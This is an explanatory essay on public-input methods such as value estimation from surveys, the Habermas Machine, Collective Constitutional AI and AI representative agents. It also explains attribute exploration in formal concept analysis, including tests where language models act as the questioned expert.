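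In spring 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted the public on its future energy policy, partly to avoid the resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. In the survey, 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. On average, they gave the most points to the municipality taking the lead (29) and residents doing it themselves (22), and the fewest to becoming a major energy supplier (5). The survey also collected written reasons from 876 people for their choices.

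Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used the answers to estimate how each person ranked five values. They linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons people gave for that option mentioned the value. The simplest method scored each value by adding up the points a person gave to the options linked to it.

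Suppose someone gives 60 points to residents doing it themselves and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. They explain only the first choice, writing that residents should make their own decisions.

| Value | Score from points alone | Score after using the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
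| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature start tied for first because they are linked to both options. But the reason mentions only self-determination, so the method stops counting those 60 points towards cost-effectiveness and nature. It then uses the reason to break the remaining tie, which puts self-determination first.

Two evaluators read some of the answers and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. Where they agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the method that used only the reasons and 27.0% for the one that used only the points. Nearly all of the improvement over points alone came from reading the reasons. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

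When a person's points conflict with their reasons, the program may have misinterpreted the reasons, or the person may be inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues proposed going back first to the participants with the largest conflicts and asking whether the program had interpreted their reasons correctly. The participants' corrections would also help the program interpret everyone else's reasons.

They tested this by simulation, using existing labels in place of new replies. The targeted follow-up did not clearly beat choosing people at random or choosing the reasons for which the program's predictions were least certain. It tended to select people who had written little. If someone's reasons mention only one value, the other four are tied, which can look like a large conflict with their points but gives the program little information.

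The study evaluated ways of interpreting the survey, so it doesn't show whether the answers changed the municipality's policy.

### Statements, votes and an AI mediator

The energy survey fixed its options in advance. On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, participants can write their own statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree or differ.

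Suppose a dining hall has one group of 60 diners and another of 40. Everyone in the first group and no one in the second supports "curry every Monday", while 60% of each group supports "label the spicy dishes". Both statements get 60% overall, but only the second has a majority in both groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that votes on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind people's views, which may be important for finding a compromise.

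In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes the compromise itself. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will agree if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

In groups of about five, each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the statements to show. The members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system then produces revised statements for another vote. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

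In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by the gap between the percentages agreeing and disagreeing with a position. In a group of five split three to two, the gap is 20 points, and it rises to 60 if one person joins the majority. The gap grew by about eight points on average, as if one person had done so in one of every five groups. In a comparison experiment, people who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't move closer together. But views also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

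The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly was an experiment and did not set policy, and its members did not hear the expert testimony that is usual in citizens' assemblies.

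### Public input to AI systems

Some developers train a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to let the public help write one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans used Polis to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own. The sample was meant to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography.

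In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on a constitution based on public input and compared it with a model trained on the developer's established principles. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the publicly guided model showed less social bias, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal or even better.

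The experiment is direct evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour, because the researchers had a second model for comparison. It doesn't show that the participants would have recognised the change as what they wanted. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* also objects that the experiment did not make public discourse the source of Claude's values.

OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes experiments with democratic processes that the company funded in the same year. Researchers have since looked for ways to consult people more often. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with publicly owned models repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise a constitution with their citizens. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested AI agents that each represent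 one person in a discussion.

The 746 American participants each tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities in AI safety. For privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

| Method | How it worked | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
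| Representation | An agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI system | One system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after representation, so people who send an agent may lose some of the chance to reconsider. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among people. Opinions split evenly, but participants hadn't tried a discussion among people, because no discussion in the study included more than one person. The budgets were an exercise, so the study measured people's reactions and not any effect on an AI system.

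### Who takes part and who sets the questions

The food-donation project did not include the people who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know how donations reach them, and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. Recruiting volunteers by email also produced a group that was white except for one person. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients and recruit more people from minorities in the next version.

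Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the Habermas Machine's training data, which included too few people over 65. They say the system did equally well with the representative sample but still call for tests on particular groups.

A national sample raises a different problem for AI systems that people use in many countries. *Living constitutions* objects that the largest developers don't design their models' norms around any one country's laws or democratic traditions, and it proposes national constitutions in response. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that besides being asked before a system's release, people need a way to raise problems together after using it, much as voters can withdraw their consent from a government.

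Organisers also influence the result by choosing what to ask. In the food project, participants could weigh only the listed features. The researchers chose these from earlier interviews with the groups involved, keeping those that people mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed. They left out each organisation's type and address because these might prompt prejudice about its clients. They accept that their own views may have influenced the design, and they planned to let participants comment on the features online. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) goes further, arguing that the public should have a say in an AI system's objectives and infrastructure as well as its data.

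The Habermas Machine's goal of agreement is controversial. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

The 2024 paper replies that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. It also found that minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Organisers could change the voting rule to raise or lower this weight, but they would have to justify the choice.

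### A model in place of the voter

A model can vote for a person on thousands of questions that the person has no time to answer. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes AI representatives for deliberation, argues that existing tools make the mediator faster but still require participants to read, write and come back.

A model may still vote differently from the person it represents. For one delivery manager in the food project, the learned model and the written rule each matched only 74% of the manager's answers to new comparisons. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates inaccurate estimates of people's preferences. Staff can also overrule the recommendations.

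Predicted votes have a smaller role in the Habermas Machine, where they determine which statements people see before voting themselves. A wrong prediction can hide a statement the group would have liked, but it can't approve one on the group's behalf. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, and suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

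Another risk of having agents argue on people's behalf is that some may argue more effectively than others. Anthis and colleagues tested this in 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people. They scored how closely the final budget matched what each person wanted, from 0 to 100. If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group divides it equally, that person's score is 80.

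People had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Two people with equally strong preferences could therefore have unequal influence if one wrote better instructions or had a better model.

In the study with people, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, though they haven't tested this. They also recommend using agents to add to people's participation rather than replace it.

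Simulated people may also agree too easily. All 1,000 earlier discussions in which agents drafted a written policy ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. Anthis and colleagues switched the task to budgets to create real disagreement.

### What a comparison group would add

Suppose 412 Food Rescue starts using its algorithm and deliveries to poor areas rise by 10% over the next year. The algorithm may have caused the increase, or a supermarket near those areas may have started donating. The nonprofit could find out by using the algorithm on randomly chosen days and the old method on the others.

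Even then, it wouldn't know whether participation had helped, because a formula written by one employee might have worked as well. Testing that would require a third set of days using such a formula. Similarly, the interviews show that people who helped build the algorithm trusted it, but not whether clients or volunteers who had no part in building it would trust it more than one designed by staff alone.

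The Dutch municipality would find it even harder to show that its survey reduced resistance to energy projects. It would need to compare itself with similar municipalities that hadn't consulted their residents, and these might differ in other ways. It could more easily test the effect of its own questions. If it gave random halves of the public different lists of options and the results supported different policies, it would know that the list was influencing the decision.

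## Questioning procedures that collect and organise what people know

The cook told the assistant earlier that every meat dinner in this kitchen is hot and takes long to prepare, which halved the number of questions for the resident. But people who know a subject well seldom list everything they know, because much of it seems too obvious to mention. Attribute exploration is a procedure that draws out such facts and establishes when the list is complete.

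### Tables, concepts and implications

Attribute exploration belongs to formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s. The field's central idea is that a concept has two parts, the things it covers and the features they share. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, traces this idea to the Port-Royal Logic of 1662.

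The method starts with a table that has a row for each thing and a column for each yes/no feature. In Obiedkov's *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts*, the rows are five lunches based on a Paris restaurant's menu.

| Lunch | Pumpkin soup | Black carrots | Pork | Vegetables | Ice cream | Chocolate mousse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × | | | × | | × |
| 2 | | × | | × | | × |
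| 3 | × | | | × | × | |
| 4 | | × | × | | | × |
| 5 | × | | × | | | × |

Lunches 1 and 3 share soup and vegetables, and no other lunch has both. When a set of things and a set of features match exactly in this way, they form a concept. Both pork lunches also include mousse, so the concept is "pork and mousse" rather than "pork" alone. Six features allow 64 combinations, but this table has only 15 concepts. They form a hierarchy in which "soup" is above the narrower "soup and vegetables".

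Several implications hold in the table. Pork implies mousse, and ice cream implies soup and vegetables.

A rule that holds in a table may be false elsewhere. *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024), which describes a program for this kind of analysis, uses a table of planets in which every medium-sized planet is far from the sun and has a moon. The table has only two medium-sized planets, so it is weak evidence about planets in general. In attribute exploration, an expert who knows more than the table contains checks each rule.

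### Questioning the cook

The assistant keeps a list of rules that the cook has confirmed and a list of example dinners. Both lists can start empty. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a set of features, called the premise, starting with the empty set.
2. Find the examples that have all these features, and list every other feature they share.
3. Ask the cook whether every dinner with the premise also has those other features.
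4. If the cook says yes, add the rule. If not, the cook names a dinner that breaks it. Add that dinner to the examples and return to step 2 with the same premise.
5. Once a premise is settled, move to the next one, skipping any set that lacks a feature the confirmed rules require. Stop when none are left.

If no example has the premise, none can contradict a conclusion, so the assistant asks about all the remaining features at once, as it does in its first question.

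| Question | Cook's answer |
|---|---|
| Is every dinner hot, spicy and slow, with meat? | No. The vegetable curry is hot and spicy, but quick and without meat. |
| Is every dinner hot and spicy? | No. The beef stew is hot and slow, with meat, but mild. |
| Is every dinner hot? | No. The chilli bean salad is spicy and slow, but cold and without meat. |
| Is every dinner with meat hot and slow? | Yes. |
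| Does every hot, slow dinner contain meat? | No. The lentil curry is hot, slow and spicy, without meat. |

After five questions, the assistant can work out whether every other possible rule about these features is true without asking the cook. For example, "Every spicy dinner is hot" is false because the bean salad is spicy but not hot, and "Every spicy dinner with meat is slow" follows from the rule the cook confirmed.

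### What is proved, and what it can cost

According to the main theorem of *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* (Borchmann, 2018), the procedure always ends if the expert answers correctly. Every true implication between the listed features then follows from the confirmed rules, every false one has a counterexample among the examples, and no smaller set of rules would be enough. The assistant also never asks a question whose answer it could have worked out.

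The theorem guarantees the fewest rules, but not the fewest counterexamples. A less helpful cook could have made the assistant ask ten questions instead of five. The cook might have answered the first question with a plain cold salad, which has none of the four features. The salad can't refute any rule about spicy or hot dinners, so the assistant would have had to ask about those separately. The assistant can avoid this by asking for counterexamples with as many of the listed features as possible, which keeps their number to the minimum (four in this kitchen). The difference grows with the number of features. If 20 features have no implications between them, the assistant needs 20 questions with the most helpful counterexamples and 1,048,575 with the least helpful.

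Some domains need a huge number of rules no matter how helpful the expert is. Suppose a restaurant offers ten courses with two dishes each, and adds coffee to any meal that includes at least one dish from every course. The cook can explain this in one sentence. But the premise of an implication can only list features that must all be present, so it can't contain "soup or salad". The assistant therefore needs a separate rule for each of the 1,024 ways to pick one dish per course.

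### Starting with what is already known

Old menus can replace most of the questions. If last week's menu had included the vegetable curry, the beef stew, the bean salad and the lentil curry, the assistant would have needed to ask only whether every dinner with meat is hot and slow.

Giving the assistant rules that are already known also saves questions. With the four features used so far, the assistant can't express a rule such as "every quick dinner is spicy", because "quick" is only the absence of "slow". It could add the opposites "quick", "cold", "mild" and "without meat" as features. The cook would then have to confirm seven rules, four of which are just that no dinner is both hot and cold, both spicy and mild, and so on. If the assistant is given these four at the start, the cook has to confirm only three.

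### Experts who know only part of the domain

The basic procedure assumes an expert who knows everything about the domain. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (Felde and Stumme, 2019) uses the sports of the Tokyo Olympics to show why this is difficult. An expert can refute "every sport has events for men and events for women" by naming artistic swimming, which had only women's events. But the basic procedure also requires the expert to report every other listed feature of artistic swimming, such as how often it had been an Olympic sport. An extension lets experts leave features blank or answer "I don't know", and Felde and Stumme adapt it so that several people can combine what they know.

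Combining knowledge has limits when people know about different features. Suppose a waiter knows which dinners are hot and which contain meat, while a kitchen hand knows which are slow and which contain meat. The waiter can confirm that all dinners with meat are hot, and the kitchen hand can confirm that they are all slow. Neither can decide whether every hot, slow dinner contains meat, because that involves all three features. Hanika and Zumbrägel (2017), in *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration*, prove that such a group can be sure of deciding a rule only if one member knows about all the features in it. The group may still refute other rules by combining what its members know about the same example. If the waiter knows that the lentil curry is hot and meatless, and the kitchen hand knows that it is slow, together they can refute the rule that every hot, slow dinner contains meat.

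### Experts who contradict each other

Majority voting is a risky way to settle disagreements about rules. Suppose three cooks disagree about what counts as a dinner. Emil includes a cold meat terrine that takes a day to make. Farah includes carpaccio, a cold dish of raw beef that is quick to make. Dina includes neither.

| Cook | Meat implies slow | Slow implies hot | Meat implies hot |
|---|---|---|---|
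| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each cook is consistent, but the majority accepts two rules that together imply the rule it rejects. Felde and Stumme (2021), in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts*, warn against merging different views in this way, partly because a small change in the underlying table can greatly change the set of rules.

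They suggest recording who accepts each rule, much as one might record when a rule applies. Their example is a bus and tram stop in Kassel. On every day of the week, all the lines that run there in the early morning also run during working hours. The rule that all the lines running during working hours also run in the evening holds only on Sundays. If the assistant treats each cook like a day of the week, it can store "meat implies slow" as a rule for Dina and Emil.

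Felde and Stumme (2022), in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, give a procedure for finding the rules a whole group shares, and discuss repeating it for smaller groups. One counterexample from any member removes a rule from the shared list. The procedure identifies conflicts but doesn't resolve them. If the conflict were over whether carpaccio counts as dinner, a household assistant couldn't settle it by looking in the kitchen and would have to ask the resident.

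### Preferences in the same form as facts

Obiedkov's main idea is that preferences can also be written as implications. In his example, someone likes lunches 2 and 3 best, then lunch 1, then lunches 4 and 5, with no order within either pair. This person prefers every lunch with vegetables to every lunch with pork.

To express this as an implication, Obiedkov makes a new table with a row for each ordered pair of lunches. Its columns record which features lunch A has, which features lunch B has, which features they agree on, and whether B is at least as good as A. Five lunches and six features give 25 rows and 19 columns. The preference for vegetables becomes:

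A has pork, and B has vegetables → B is at least as good as A.

The columns for agreement can express ceteris paribus preferences. The person doesn't always prefer ice cream to mousse, because lunch 3 has ice cream, lunch 2 has mousse, and neither ranks above the other. But when both lunches include soup, the person prefers the one with ice cream. So the implication holds if its premise also requires A and B to agree on soup.

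With preferences in this form, the assistant could question the resident in the same way as the cook. It would propose a preference, and the resident would either confirm it or name two lunches that contradict it. A "yes" to "vegetables over pork" would settle six of the ten pairs of lunches. However, the resident has to think of exceptions, which is harder than choosing between two lunches. People can miss them, as one participant did when describing acceptable email addresses. Obiedkov proposes this use of attribute exploration but leaves the algorithm to later work.

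Drawing conclusions is also harder for preferences than for facts. A computer can quickly check whether one implication follows from others. For ceteris paribus preferences, Obiedkov's *Parameterized ceteris paribus preferences over atomic conjunctions under conservative semantics* (2017) proves that the same check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of features. Obiedkov's earlier algorithm can take exponentially longer as features are added, but its running time grows only in proportion to the number of stated preferences.

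Storing facts and preferences together helps the assistant avoid inferring a broader preference than the evidence supports. Both pork lunches on the menu include mousse, so the person may dislike only that combination. Obiedkov therefore records the weaker preference, "vegetables over pork with mousse", and keeps "pork implies mousse" as a separate fact. Together they imply "vegetables over pork" for the current menu. If the restaurant starts serving pork with ice cream instead of mousse, the assistant drops the fact and no longer draws that conclusion, but it keeps the weaker preference.

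### Other ways to organise answers

In a Delphi study, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. They then see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds. In a wiki survey, participants compare or vote on short statements and can add their own, as on Polis. A language model can also interview people one at a time, as GPT-4 did in the experiments on reading tastes and email addresses.

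| Scheme | What each person does | Result | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute exploration | Confirms rules or gives counterexamples | Rules and examples | When every possible rule is settled |
| Delphi study | Answers, reads the group's answers, revises | A group estimate and the remaining disagreement | After a set number of rounds, or when answers stop changing |
| Wiki survey | Compares or votes on statements, or adds one | A growing list of statements with levels of support | When the organisers close it |
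| Interview by a language model | Answers questions in ordinary language | A transcript from which the model predicts other answers | When time or questions run out |

Delphi studies suit quantities that experts can only estimate, such as next year's food prices. But experts may move towards the group's answer to avoid standing out, so agreement doesn't prove that they have learned anything. Wiki surveys can bring up ideas the organisers hadn't thought of, although statements submitted late receive fewer votes. Neither method checks whether the answers are logically consistent.

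Interviews are the most flexible of these schemes, but they depend on the model asking good questions, and the models in the *PrefDisco* tests asked very few. A formal procedure could choose the questions instead, as in BED-LLM, and the model could then phrase them in ordinary words.

### Language models as the expert

A human expert may not have the patience for hundreds of questions, so several researchers have put them to a language model. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, questioned models based on BERT, an early language model, about gender, occupation, place and period to find out what rules the models themselves had learned. The resulting rules showed gender biases about occupations. Their method adapts a 1992 algorithm that uses membership and equivalence queries. A language model can't check a whole set of rules, as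 an equivalence query requires, so the program compares the rules with the model's answers to a random batch of examples and stops when it finds no disagreement.

Learning facts about the world is harder, because the model's answers also have to be true. In *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild existing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how the terms in a field relate. They asked four open models questions such as whether algae can be considered a subcategory of plants. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 when the learned statements match the original exactly and falls when statements are missing or false. For five small ontologies, the average score ranged from 0.28 for types of cell to 0.48 for football. When a program that knew the original ontology answered instead, the scores were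 between 0.89 and 1, so most of the errors came from the models' answers, not the choice of questions.

The models tended to say yes too often, especially to long questions. Llama 3 recovered 95% of the true statements on average, but only 22% of the statements in its ontologies were true. Mistral's answers led to the false conclusion that all carnivores are mammals. Splitting long questions into short ones helped, and so did asking in plain English. With a simple instruction to the model, the average score was 0.51 for plain English questions and 0.26 for questions in a formal notation. Some true statements, such as that carnivores eat animals, counted as errors only because the reference was incomplete.

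Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, applied attribute exploration to rare ataxias, diseases that impair coordination. Their system might ask whether every disease with ataxia, tremor and shrinkage of the cerebellum also causes slurred speech. A small language model looked up descriptions of the diseases, then either accepted the rule or named a disease as a counterexample. The rules' F1 scores were only 0.22 to 0.30 in runs that started with ten symptoms, and rose to between 0.25 and 0.41 in runs that started with 20. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.67 without looking anything up, but its run covered only 15 diseases and 30 symptoms.

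Even a small share of wrong entries in a table can hide many of the true rules. Suppose a true rule applies to 20 diseases, and for each one the model has a 5% chance of wrongly marking the symptom in the conclusion as absent. The chance that none of the 20 becomes a false counterexample is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In one test, GPT-4o-mini filled in a complete table of 122 diseases and 160 symptoms. Of the rules that held in its table, 91% were correct, but they covered only 36% of the true ones. This was partly because the disease descriptions often left out symptoms that the reference data included.

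Yang and Lee's system logs its conflicts so that a human expert can inspect them. In one run with Llama 3.2, it recorded 132 contradictions but accepted no corrections. The system also doesn't withdraw a rule when later evidence contradicts it. The models tested were small or already dated by late 2026, so the scores are a better guide to how errors spread than to what the best current models could do.

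### What the list of features leaves out

Attribute exploration is complete only for the features on its list. If the assistant's list had included "hot", "spicy" and "slow" but not "meat", every combination would have been possible. The assistant would then have found no rules, even though the theorem's guarantee of completeness would still have held.

The list of terms often depends on which data are convenient. The curated records for Yang and Lee's 122 diseases contained 850 symptoms. Yang and Lee kept only the 160 whose exact names appeared in the disease descriptions, so the rules they scored could not include the other 690. Magnini and colleagues' program also needs its list of terms in advance.

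The choice of features also affects how many rules are needed. In the restaurant with ten courses, adding a feature such as "has a starter" for each course would reduce the 1,024 rules to 21. Two rules for each course would link its dishes to its new feature, and one more would state that a meal with all ten courses includes coffee.

People can help find missing features. In the repertory grid, an interview technique that the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s, the interviewer presents three things and asks how two are alike but different from the third. The assistant could ask this about three dinners. A language model can also suggest features, as in Yang and Lee's system, but these features may be hard to check. When the three small models started with ten symptoms, they accepted 660 rules, but only 76 of these used features that Yang and Lee could match to their reference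 data.

The assistant can add a feature without starting again. Suppose the cook mentions garlic. The assistant first asks which of its four examples contain garlic, and all do except the beef stew. It then asks whether every dinner with garlic is spicy, and the cook names a mild garlic roast. When it asks whether every spicy dinner contains garlic, the cook says yes. The old rule still holds, and the assistant has no more questions to ask. It now knows that a resident who turns down spicy dinners may be objecting to the garlic, so it can ask the cook to make a spicy dinner without it.
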